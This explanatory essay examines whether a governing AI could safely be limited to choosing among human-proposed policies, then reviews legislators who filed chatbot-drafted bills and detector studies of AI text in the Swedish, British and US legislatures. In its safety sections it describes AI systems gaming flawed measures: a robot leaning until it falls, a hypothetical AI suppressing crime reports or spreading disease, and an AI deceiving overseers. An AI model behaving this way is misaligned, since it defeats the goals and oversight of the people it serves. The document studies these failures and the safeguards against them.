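# Human-sponsored proposals drafted with AI, and how to tell whose proposals they are

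## Why would anyone restrict an AI to policies that humans have proposed?

Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* reported that the city council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who introduced it, disclosed ChatGPT's role only after the mayor had signed it. Anyone who looked up the ordinance before then would have seen a councillor's name on it and reasonably taken it for a human proposal.

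A governing AI would be far more powerful than today's chatbots and would choose policies for a whole society. One suggested safeguard, the human-proposed restriction, is to let it choose only from a menu of options that humans have put forward. If legislators already sign bills that a chatbot wrote, a human name on a proposal may be weaker evidence of human origin than this rule needs.

AI-drafted bills, whose wording came mainly from a language model such as ChatGPT, already exist, but the governing AI is hypothetical. Governments have so far given AI much smaller jobs. In September 2025, an AI system called Diella appeared on a screen before Albania's parliament as minister for public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama had appointed it to root out corruption in government contracts, according to WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). A year later, the United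 Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). The first role covers only procurement and the second is advisory, so neither amounts to choosing a country's policies.

### What a governing AI would do

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, start with taxes and public spending. A parliament sets both periodically, but its members cannot absorb all the economic data or the wishes of millions of people, so they make educated guesses. An AI that could absorb all of it might find better rates. It would need a model of the world that estimates how likely each outcome is under each policy. It would also need a definition of a good outcome, and well-meaning designers could disagree about that. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula, a single parameter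 determines how individual satisfaction is combined into a score for society. Depending on the setting, the score can be the average over everybody or the satisfaction of the worst-off person. Two designers who picked different settings could therefore get different budgets.

Errors in such a definition may do little damage as long as the chooser considers only ordinary options. For example, a governing AI might score policies by recorded crime. Among the things cities usually do, such as lighting streets or adding patrols, policies that lower recorded crime mostly lower actual crime too. But if the AI considers every possible policy, the top scorer may well be one that makes crimes impossible to report or confines everybody to their homes.

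Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this pattern in *Embedded Agency* as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes hard for the measure. They add that a measure can hold up well under gentle pressure and then fail abruptly when the pressure grows, with no earlier sign of the failure. After ten good years under a cautious governing AI, people would therefore still know rather little about how a more capable successor with the same goal would behave.

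*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which people value several goods, scarce resources force trade-offs among them, and an AI's goal includes only some of them. The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the goal. To represent scarce resources, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. With an even split, each quantity is 5 and the total is 20. If the system pushes the first two as high as the cap allows, they reach about 7.1 each, the other two drop to zero, and the total falls to about 14. The system's own score, which counts only the first two, rises from 10 to about 14.

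The general theorem has a worse result than the example. Fully optimising any fixed, incomplete goal leaves people worse off without limit if no amount of the measured goods can make up for an unlimited fall in the unmeasured ones, and if the unmeasured ones can fall far enough. Those conditions are substantive, and courts and budgets would stop an actual government long before it optimised anything completely. Still, a governing AI would be one of the worst places to test how far the theorem applies because, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out, a single bad action could outweigh everything such a system had achieved.

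### Letting humans write the menu

Two obvious places to intervene are the goal and the search. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, people gain if they can revise the goal at regular intervals as they see the results. Restricting the search keeps the AI from reaching the strange policies at the far end of its ranking, so an error in the ranking does less harm.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer take the second route by filtering the AI's options. They let an opaque AI choose freely, but only among actions that they can forecast to be safe. An action counts as safe if, with high probability, it leaves society in a condition from which the best available policy could still reach some minimum level of expected welfare. This allows mistakes that people can recover from. The weakness is the forecasting, because with a poor model of the world few actions pass, and in the limit the AI does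 nothing.

Under the human-proposed restriction, humans supply the options and the AI only chooses among them. This replaces the forecast with the question of whether a human proposed the option, which is, or at least seems, much easier to check.

The first purpose of the restriction is safety. Human proposals are mostly of familiar kinds, and their effects are mostly survivable in roughly the sense just given. A new parking levy, for example, resembles levies that other cities have lived through. Proposers also have a great deal of unstated knowledge about what people will put up with, and they usually have to live under the result. Human governments have still caused famines with policies that humans thought up unaided, so the claim is only that a list of human proposals contains far fewer disasters than a list of everything an AI could think of.

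The restriction that provides this safety may also rule out the best policy, because that policy may be one nobody has proposed. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) distinguish surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value, from flourishing, the expected value of the future if that catastrophe doesn't happen. The restriction raises the first somewhat but may lower the second.

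The restriction also bears on legitimacy, because people who govern themselves help make their policies as well as benefit from them. A similar concern arose in the Albanian dispute, where many members of parliament thought that a non-human could not hold office at all, however useful it might be against corruption. Limiting an AI to a menu of human proposals partly addresses that complaint, since every policy in force would at least have started with a citizen or a representative. Much of the complaint remains, though, because a large menu will contain a proposal to raise the fuel tax and another to lower it, and whoever picks between them is governing. In a parliament, humans both propose and vote, while the restriction only ensures that they propose.

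The third purpose, accountability, requires a person who answers for each proposal. Journalists can question the person who introduced it, and voters can remove her. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that the problem of holding a deceptive AI to account is still unsolved, so it is useful to have a named human. But she answers only for proposing the policy, and can fairly say that she did not choose it.

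Human sponsorship can serve one of these purposes without serving another. If a senator reads a chatbot's bill closely, agrees with it and defends it in public, voters have somebody to hold responsible. But her support doesn't ensure that the bill is of a kind humans tend to propose, which the safety argument depends on.

### Ordinary options and the quantilizer

Researchers have a more careful version of the safety argument that uses a base distribution. This is a list of options and their probabilities, which a cautious chooser treats as ordinary and reasonably safe. Here the options would be the policies humans tend to propose. People constantly propose small changes to fees and speed limits, so these have a high probability. They occasionally propose abolishing money, so that has a very low one. A scheme that no human would ever propose has a probability of zero.

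A quantilizer uses such a distribution to limit its choices. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains it in plain terms. If the base distribution consists of a thousand equally likely proposals, the quantilizer ranks them by its own score, keeps the top hundred, say, and picks one of those at random. An ordinary maximiser would pick the highest-scoring proposal.

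Picking at random can be safer than taking the top-ranked option, because errors concentrate at the top of the ranking, where an option can arrive by being excellent or by exploiting a flaw in the score. Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who draws at random will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting any, while someone who searches the heap with a faulty idea of what makes an apple good may go straight to the rotten one. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer that cuts cancer rates by spreading some other fatal disease. That plan might score highly, but humans hardly ever propose such things, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

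Some evidence suggests that most of the protection comes from the human examples. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution and giving the AI a deliberately flawed score. Agents that simply maximised the score exploited its flaws in all three games. For example, a simulated hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than those agents in every game. Compared with a program that merely imitated the human players, they did clearly better in the hopping game, at the strictest setting, and somewhat worse in the other two. These are toy problems, and their results shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about tax policy.

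Carey's theoretical results bear more directly on the restriction. He assumes that the human examples make up, at least on average, for whatever the designers left out of the stated goal. If that holds, and there is no limit to how bad the unstated part of the goal can get, then there is also no limit to how badly a system can perform if it gives any weight to an action the humans never take. That is close to a formal case for restricting an AI to policies that humans have proposed, but it requires the proposals to come from people whose habits really do carry the missing information.

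Restricting an AI to human-proposed policies is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer in one respect. An AI that takes the highest-scoring proposal is still a maximiser over a shorter list, so it will pick a bad proposal if that one happens to score highest. But quantilizers also have problems. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem for a government that passes a budget every year. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. For public policy, the natural answer is that legislatures produce one in their ordinary work, so it matters how they do it.

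### Who writes a bill

The sponsor of a bill is the person who formally introduces it and answers for it. The drafter is the person or system that wrote the text. In most legislatures, the sponsor and drafter were often different people long before chatbots existed, though outsiders tend to assume they are the same.

Suppose a member of a legislature wants landlords to fit better locks. She may have got the idea from a constituent's letter, her party's programme or a police association. Her staff look up the current law and write a page on what should change. A lobbyist for the lock manufacturers may offer them a few clauses, or a complete model bill that the industry has already taken to other legislatures. The request then goes to a professional drafting office, where lawyers who take no public position on locks turn it into legal text. Britain has the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel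 for government bills, each house of the United States Congress has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, and Porto Alegre's council has a drafting section. The member introduces the bill under her own name. A committee takes evidence and amends the text, sometimes so heavily that little of the original remains, and then the whole chamber votes.

By that point the sponsor may have written none of the words. Small councils take shortcuts with much the same result. Rosário told a Brazilian newspaper that councillors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does something similar by drawing on laws already online.

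He has a point about authorship, since a sponsor's name was never good evidence of who wrote a bill. But it was excellent evidence that some human had written it, because the staff, the lobbyists, the lawyers and the councillors in the next city were all human. Nobody designing a safeguard had to ask which of them wrote it. A law copied from another city has also been tried there, so people can go and see how it worked. A chatbot's text may closely follow such a law, or it may contain a provision that no legislature has ever tried, and the councillor's name doesn't show which. The provenance problem is that a human sponsor's name on a proposal does not show whether a human originated it.

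## What happened when legislators introduced texts written by chatbots?

Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance is the best documented case. The city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has published an account on its website that includes Rosário's instruction to ChatGPT and shows the reply side by side with the drafting section's revision. The bill, the legal opinion on it and the signed law are also public. These records settle most of the points on which newspapers disagreed, and they show, clause by clause, which parts came from the councillor, which from ChatGPT and which from the council's staff.

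### One sentence in, eight articles out

When thieves stole a water meter in Porto Alegre, the customer usually had to pay for the new one. Constituents had complained to Rosário about this, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a story To Vima also carried, that he asked the city's water and sewage department (DMAE) for help and never got an answer. Without ChatGPT, his assistant would have had to work out how the department functions, and somebody would then have had to check the bill against Brazil's very long constitution.

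In a single sentence, Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal bill that would stop the department from charging property owners for replacing a stolen meter. He also specified that the bill should originate in the legislature, not the executive. This mattered because only the mayor may introduce bills on certain subjects, and the council's lawyers later checked whether this was one of them. Both the policy and the procedural knowledge in the prompt came from Rosário.

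ChatGPT replied in about 15 seconds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. The reply had a title, eight articles and a justification (the statement of reasons that accompanies a Brazilian bill). Rosário was using GPT-3.5, which was then ChatGPT's default model and is very weak by current standards.

News reports gave three different lengths for the prompt, but all three roughly match the one-sentence Portuguese original on the council's website. The original has 49 words, the figure in Singh's *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (2023). It has 239 characters without spaces, close to the "around 250" in Scottish Legal News, and 287 with spaces, close to the 289 that Global Voices reported.

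### Did the text go in unchanged?

According to AP's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023), Rosário presented the text to his colleagues "without making a single change". Global Voices reported that the text was incomplete and that he had to go back to ChatGPT after the drafting section warned him. Both reports can be true, given the dates in the council's account.

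On 7 June 2023, Rosário's office copied ChatGPT's whole reply into the council's electronic filing system as a draft bill. The eight articles were complete, but the justification had reached ChatGPT's length limit and stopped in the middle of a sentence about negligent owners. Apparently nobody in the office had read the text to the end before filing it. The council's drafting section told the office that something was missing, and on 21 June the office sent a new version with a complete justification, which ChatGPT had also written. Rosário made no changes of his own.

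The drafting section then made changes that Fox News's phrase "written entirely by ChatGPT" leaves out. On 23 June it returned a revised bill that turned eight free-standing articles into one new article, 20-A, in the city's 1987 law on water and sewage services. The drafters also replaced ChatGPT's everyday expression for a water meter with the technical term and deleted an article that would have let DMAE issue supplementary rules.

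Some of their edits changed the substance. ChatGPT's articles protected the property owner, as the prompt had asked, while the revised bill protected the user of the service, which presumably includes a tenant who pays the water bill. The drafters also made DMAE responsible for maintaining the new meter; ChatGPT had mentioned maintenance only in the justification. Even so, they added no new policy, since everything the ordinance requires has some counterpart in ChatGPT's draft.

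The justification went through with much less editing. According to the council's account, the drafting section left it alone, but the bill as filed, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), has a few small changes, so somebody must have edited it. For example, the last paragraph now promises to protect the rights of users of the service, where ChatGPT had written "property owners". The same paragraph still opens with "Com a este Projeto de Lei", roughly "With the this bill", which keeps the extra "a" from ChatGPT's "Com a esta lei".

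The filed bill is also dated 7 June, two weeks before Rosário's office sent in the justification it contains, so the date is misleading for that part of the text.

### What Rosário asked for and what ChatGPT added

The prompt asked for one rule, that DMAE must not charge for replacing a stolen meter. ChatGPT's draft began with that rule and went on to several that Rosário had not mentioned:

- The owner must report the theft to DMAE immediately.
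- DMAE must install a new meter within 30 days of the report.
- If DMAE misses that deadline, the owner owes nothing on the water bill for the period without a meter.
- DMAE may charge for the new meter after all if the owner was negligent about securing the old one.

The waiver of the water bill attracted the most attention. Global Voices described it as an exemption until the new meter arrived, but customers are exempt only if DMAE takes longer than 30 days to replace the meter. Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), the ordinance the mayor signed, keeps that condition. Rosário told the local outlet Matinal that he thought the waiver was a good idea and kept it "even though it wasn't mine".

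The added waiver matters because its cost to the city depends on how late DMAE is and how much water the customer uses, while a ban on charging for meters costs the city one meter per theft. The ordinance makes no exception for large users such as hotels or factories. DMAE was the obvious place to ask whether its crews could meet a 30-day deadline, but it had not replied to Rosário. ChatGPT supplied the 30-day figure, perhaps because many Brazilian laws use it, but did not explain the choice in its reply.

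ChatGPT's negligence rule, by contrast, undid part of what Rosário had asked for, because a customer who failed to take "adequate" security measures may still have to pay. The ordinance does not define adequate measures, and the drafters had removed the article under which DMAE could have defined them.

Singh reports that Rosário did not ask ChatGPT to come up with the idea for the proposal. This is true of the ban on charges, but the deadline, the waiver and the negligence exception were also policy choices, and he first saw them in ChatGPT's reply.

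### A unanimous vote and a disclosure six days after the law took effect

Several groups examined the bill before it passed. The council's legal office found it lawful in *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), dated 20 July, because water supply is a local matter and the subject was not reserved for the mayor. The office noted, citing court decisions, that customers are normally responsible for a stolen meter because they are supposed to look after it, but it saw nothing to stop the city from taking on that responsibility by law. An opinion of this kind covers only legality, so councillors still had to judge whether the policy was a good one.

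The Constitution and Justice Committee then considered the bill (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, *Parecer CCJ*, 2023), and The Brasilians mentions several committees. The full council of 36 approved it unanimously in October. Signatures on the copy that the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre (2023) published show that councillors were signing the final text by 20 October. Mayor Sebastião Melo signed the ordinance on 23 November, and it took effect the same day. On 29 November, Rosário announced on X that ChatGPT had written it.

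He told AP that if he had revealed this earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". According to Global Voices, he also wanted to start a debate about the use of AI, and he argued that it could save politicians and public servants time for more essential work. His guess about how his colleagues would have reacted deserves some suspicion, since he was defending a secret he had kept from them. But it does show that he kept quiet because he expected the origin of the text to matter to them. Their vote is good evidence that they liked the ordinance, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted how he produced it.

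Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, called the episode a "dangerous precedent". He told the Brazilian news site G1 that it was strange and had never happened before, but that no law prohibited it. He worried less about water meters than about more complex laws with other kinds of impact. Singh writes that Sossmeier disapproved "at first", so he may have softened later.

His worry about complexity is reasonable. Anybody can read the water-meter ordinance in two minutes and understand each rule, and 36 councillors were free to object to the waiver. A clause that nobody asked for would be much easier to miss in a tax code.

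### Two texts that came with a label

Some months before Rosário's experiment, two American legislators had used ChatGPT and disclosed it publicly. Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, introduced S.31, a bill to regulate generative AI models whose title began "An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT". According to Global Voices, Finegold said that ChatGPT had produced about 70 percent of what he and his staff needed and that people had to do the rest.

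The title of S.31 does not identify which provisions ChatGPT wrote, or whether any of the ideas were new to Finegold when he read them. The Porto Alegre proposal had no label before the vote, but readers can now use its published file to separate the human's work from the machine's far more exactly than the title of S.31 allows.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic US representative from California, introduced a resolution in January 2023 that urged Congress to focus on AI. ChatGPT had written the text from a short instruction, and Lieu announced this when he introduced it. The resolution was partly a demonstration, so he had a reason to disclose how it was written. The exact wording mattered little because a resolution of this type expresses the opinion of the House and creates no legal duties.

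Neither text got through. S.31 did not become law and the House did not adopt Lieu's resolution.

### Arizona's definition of a deepfake

In Arizona, a chatbot contributed less, but to a law with wider reach. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative, was writing HB 2394, a bill on deepfakes, which are fabricated images, videos or recordings of real people. The law lets candidates and other residents ask a court to declare that a recording of them is fake. While drafting it, Kolodin got stuck on how to define a deepfake.

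According to NBC News' *Arizona lawmaker uses ChatGPT to help craft legislation to combat deepfakes*, the original report on the case, Kolodin used ChatGPT to help define "digital impersonation", the law's term for a deepfake. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, signed the bill on Tuesday, 21 May 2024. The report appeared later that week, and Hobbs's office said she had not known about the use of AI.

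Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394*, the official summary, lists votes for the bill of 55 to 0 in the House, 29 to 0 in the Senate, and 57 to 0 on final passage. The only recorded opposition was in a Senate committee, which approved the bill 5 to 2. MultiState, a firm that tracks AI legislation, considered it the first law regulating AI to be drafted with AI, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024).

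Unlike Rosário, who knew what rule he wanted and needed somebody to write it up, Kolodin could write a bill but felt he did not understand the technology. He turned to ChatGPT, which he called his "subject matter expert". PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024) quotes him telling The Guardian, "I am by no means a computer scientist." A legislator would normally take technical questions to an engineer or an academic, who might be wrong but whom other legislators could call before a committee.

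Kolodin told KJZZ that several human lawyers reviewed the wording. Lawyers can judge whether a definition is clear enough for a court to apply. Whether it fits the technology is a separate question, which Kolodin had said he could not answer himself.

A definition, though short, also has a large effect on how a statute works. If it is too narrow, people the legislature meant to protect cannot use the law, and if it is too broad, a court may have to deal with recordings that nobody had in mind. The Hill's *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law* reported that Kolodin called ChatGPT's part "probably one of the least amended portions" of the bill. He meant this as praise for its precision, and he may be right, but the other legislators may also have left the technical language alone because they found it as difficult as he did.

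### A trace of Claude in a defense bill

In 2026 the staff of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican US representative from Florida, left part of a chatbot conversation in the official summary of an amendment she had proposed to the annual defense bill. The summary, which appeared on the House Rules Committee's website, included the words "11:25 AM????Claude responded:" in the middle of the text. Claude is Anthropic's chatbot. According to El Espectador's *Congresista de EE. UU. utilizó IA para redactar enmienda*, John Hudson, a Washington Post reporter, published a screenshot of the summary.

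The New Republic's headline, *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*, goes well beyond the evidence. The stray words were in the summary, and nothing known about the case shows that Claude wrote any of the amendment itself. Luna replied on X that her staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar. She added that the lawyers who write the text of House bills are not allowed to use AI.

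Her own explanations suggest that AI did a little more than check spelling. In another post she called the passage an AI summary of the bill. Mediaite's *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI* reports that she edited her first reply on X to distinguish the summary from the amendment, and that she joked to a reporter about having teased her staff for using Claude to summarize. Most likely, somebody gave Claude the amendment or a rough description of it and pasted the answer back without removing the time stamp.

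The amendment would make the Pentagon designate its work at the southern border as a named operation within 180 days and give it a separate line in the budget, according to the list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. Mediaite's longer quotation includes the text just before the stray words, where the summary described the amendment as identical to H.R. 100 of the 118th Congress, which sat from 2023 to the start of 2025. If that is correct, the proposal had been in Congress for some time before Claude had anything to do with the summary, so humans probably did originate the proposal that carried a human's name.

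The summary still matters. The House was about to consider hundreds of amendments to the defense bill in a single week, as Picon reported in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* (2026). Few members can read them all in full, so many will know an amendment mainly from its description. Those descriptions come from the sponsors; the House Rules Committee noted in a 2025 list of amendments that it had derived the summaries from information they provided. A mistake by Claude could therefore have misled members about a text that human lawyers had written well.

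El Espectador reported that some of Luna's critics cared less about the use of AI than about the leftover words, which suggested that she had not read her own amendment. She called it an error and told her staff to check more thoroughly. The criticism is fair with regard to the summary, and it would apply equally to Rosário's unfinished justification. Both offices sent their text to officials before anyone responsible for it had noticed an obvious flaw.

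The same article cites a Forbes report that the British and Italian governments have acknowledged using AI to help review and manage amendments. This involves reading and sorting other people's proposals, so neither government is an example of a legislator outside the Americas introducing a chatbot's text.

### Does disclosure sink a bill?

The two texts whose sponsors disclosed ChatGPT's role from the start failed, while the Porto Alegre and Arizona texts, whose sponsors disclosed it only after they were signed, passed with no votes against them on the floor. This seems to support Rosário's claim that disclosure would have killed his ordinance, but there are other explanations. Most bills in most legislatures fail. S.31 would have regulated a new industry, and Lieu's resolution was largely meant to attract attention, while free replacement of stolen meters is a very popular policy. Luna's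 amendment also stayed on the Republican list, with only its description corrected.

But even if a legislator only thinks Rosário might be right, not disclosing is the safer choice, and in Porto Alegre it broke no rule.

Nobody is known to have discovered the AI's role in any of these cases from the substance or style of the text. In Porto Alegre, the drafting section received a justification that stopped mid-sentence and treated it as an ordinary incomplete filing, a sensible response in June 2023. The public knows about these texts because four sponsors chose to talk and one office forgot to delete a line. A table like this one would miss sponsors who stay silent and have careful staff.

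| Text | What the AI supplied | Who knew before the vote | How the AI's role became known | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre water-meter ordinance, 2023 | The full first draft, including a deadline, a bill waiver and a negligence exception that Rosário had not requested | Rosário; the other councillors did not know | Rosário announced it six days after the ordinance took effect | The council president called it a "dangerous precedent" |
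| Massachusetts S.31, 2023 | About 70 percent of what was needed, by Finegold's estimate | Anyone who read the title | The title disclosed it | The bill did not become law |
| Lieu's US House resolution, 2023 | The text, from a short instruction | Everyone; Lieu announced it at the start | Lieu announced it | The House did not adopt it |
| Arizona HB 2394, 2024 | The definition of "digital impersonation" | Kolodin; unclear for other legislators. The governor did not know when she signed | Kolodin told reporters after the signature | The law was already in force, and it drew attention as a probable first |
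| Luna's defense bill amendment, 2026 | Wording in the summary; no evidence that it wrote the amendment | Her staff, then the public, before the House took up the amendments | The words "Claude responded" were left in the summary | The description was corrected, and Luna told her staff to check more carefully |

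## How much legislative text is now written with AI?

Software can sometimes recognise a language model's wording in a published text, even if the sponsor never mentions using a chatbot. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people usually did little better than chance at spotting AI-written text. Suvanto and colleagues therefore trained a program to detect it in texts from two parliaments. Others have scanned the records of the US Congress, or asked legislators and their staff directly.

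### Swedish motions and British statements

The study covers 13,565 motions in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, from autumn 2021 to April 2026, and 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament from January 2021 to April 2026. In places the paper calls all of them motions, but only the Swedish documents are proposals, in which members ask the Riksdag to decide something. In a UK written statement, a minister usually puts information on the record, such as the outcome of an international meeting, and Parliament is given nothing to adopt. Only the Swedish figures therefore bear directly on the proposals a governing AI would have to choose from.

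Suvanto and colleagues made their own examples of AI-written parliamentary text to train the program. They took 1,400 texts in each language from the years before ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini condensed each one into a few bullet points. Gemini then wrote full texts from the bullet points alone for all the Swedish examples and half the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did the same for the other half. Since the AI texts cover the same subjects as the human ones, the program has to tell them apart by wording.

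The program gives every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, a weight. The starting weight is the expression's count in the AI texts minus its count in the human texts, divided by the sum of the two. An expression that occurs 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones would start at 20/40, or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of all the expressions in it, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or higher.

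Because the method is so simple, anyone can look up why a text got its score. For instance, "United Kingdom" counts as evidence of AI because human authors more often write "UK". But a single expression rarely decides the result. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" in one AI-written paragraph lowered its score only from 13.6 to 8.8.

Hardly any parliamentarians can have used a language model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any text from 2021 that the program flags as AI-written is almost certainly a false positive. It flagged one UK statement from 2021 and one Swedish motion from the 2021–22 session.

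Those results are for whole texts. Suvanto and colleagues also ran the program on each paragraph, leaving out paragraphs under 30 words and scores too close to zero, and counted the texts with at least one paragraph flagged as AI-written. A text flagged as a whole was probably drafted, or at least heavily edited, by AI, while one with a single flagged paragraph may be only AI-assisted.

| UK written statements | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph | Swedish motions | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph |
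|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The Swedish whole-text rate rose from 0.03 percent to 6.5 percent in four years. If the sessions were similarly busy, that means about 175 motions in the latest one, compared with a single false alarm in 2021–22. The UK rate barely moved until 2026, when it jumped to 2.1 percent, but that figure covers only four months. At the average pace of publication, it amounts to about half a dozen statements, which could all come from one minister's office that recently started drafting with AI.

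The paragraph figures are larger and less reliable. Subtracting the first period's false alarms leaves about 13 percent of UK statements and 8 percent of Swedish motions in the latest period. The UK figure may still be too high, because the rate there rose by half between 2021 and 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. Ministers' language may have been changing for reasons unrelated to AI, or new subjects may have brought in expressions that the program associates with AI. Suvanto and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off would bring false alarms close to zero while still classifying about nine in ten UK texts, but their yearly figures use the looser one.

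The program can also undercount AI text. Its AI examples all came from models that were current when the study was done, so it may miss some of what ChatGPT wrote in 2023. If so, the early rates are too low and the rise looks steeper than it was. The program can also miss a chatbot's draft that an author has thoroughly rewritten. We can't tell from the figures which parliament uses more AI, because Sweden has the higher rate for whole texts and the UK has the higher rate for paragraphs, and the program may work differently in the two languages.

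The Swedish rate also covers only longer motions. Detectors do badly on short texts, so Suvanto and colleagues dropped every motion under 2,000 characters, which removed about half of them. The longer motions usually consist of a brief formal request to the Riksdag followed by several paragraphs of argument, so a program that adds up words bases its result mostly on the argument. A motion could therefore count toward the 6.5 percent even if the member wrote the request herself and a chatbot supplied only the argument.

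None of the texts disclosed AI use. Suvanto and colleagues searched both collections for words such as "ChatGPT", "Claude", "Copilot" and "language model", and checked every match by hand. Members may have disclosed it elsewhere, as Rosário eventually did on X, but a colleague reading the motion would have found no disclosure there. If the program is right about even half of the Swedish motions it flagged, Rosário's silence about AI before the vote was fairly ordinary.

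### Tributes, speeches and bills in the US Congress

The widest count for the United States comes from Decker's blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*. He ran the Congressional Record and the full text of all proposed bills since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. He found that about 3 percent of floor speeches and 26 percent of extensions of remarks were largely written by AI. Extensions of remarks are texts that members add to the Record without delivering them, typically congratulations, tributes and newspaper editorials. Including floor speeches with smaller amounts of AI text nearly doubles the 3 percent figure.

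AI is therefore used most in texts with the least practical effect. A tribute to a retiring fire chief, for example, doesn't change anyone's rights or taxes, and few legislators would have written it themselves anyway.

For bills, Decker mainly asked whether AI had changed their content. He had Claude score each text on economic policy, social policy, spending, the scope of the federal government, and partisanship. In both parties, AI-written text in the Record scored as more socially progressive than human-written text, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. Bills showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but it seemed to come from resolutions, which mostly express opinions. Substantive bills showed no change, and members who used AI did not introduce more of them. Decker suspects that the difference in the Record reflects the AI companies' house style and the kinds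 of remarks that offices use chatbots to write.

He concludes that AI is not influencing legislation so far, but the five scales are too coarse to show that. In Porto Alegre, ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline and a waiver of the water bill to a one-line request, and neither addition would move a text noticeably to the left or right. A bill could contain many provisions that no human thought of and still get the score its sponsor's party usually gets.

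There are other reasons for caution too. No one has peer-reviewed the post, which Decker calls a first pass at a paper. Pangram, which sells AI detection, gave him the scans for free. His texts start in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so he can't count false alarms on earlier texts as Suvanto and colleagues did. He relies instead on Pangram's reputation for having almost none. After finding a mistake in his statistics, he also withdrew the result that staff carry their AI habits from office to office, but the post's opening summary still includes it.

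### What the House's lawyers receive

Most bills pass through the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, so running a detector on an introduced bill tests the wording of that office's lawyers. AI might have written much more of the draft the office received than of the final wording.

In August 2026 Politico reported that the House office that writes US laws was receiving many bills drafted with AI. Its reporter interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One of them said the lawyers now spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would need to write the bills from scratch. Four congressional staffers said using AI for drafting was becoming routine in the House, though one added that it still feels taboo and that people who do it tend not to talk about it.

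The typical errors are small but would matter a lot in a statute. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI can't reliably tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person described a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states, which excludes Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. AI drafts also cite existing statutes incorrectly.

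The most striking number in the coverage, a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, is weak evidence about AI. Requests rose from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Over the first 13 months, the rise was only 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Subtracting the first 60 days leaves 18,708 requests for the previous Congress and 17,616 for the current one, so after an early rush the office received slightly fewer requests than it had in the same months of the previous Congress. Growing use of chatbots would hardly produce that pattern. In January 2025 the Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers, and a party in that position has plenty of bills ready to go.

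The lawyers may still be under strain from AI, because they complain about how long each draft takes. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March 2026 that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. He said the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". Its lawyers are also less experienced on average than they were a few years ago. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* traces the loss of drafting expertise in Congress to well before chatbots, possibly to the 1970s.

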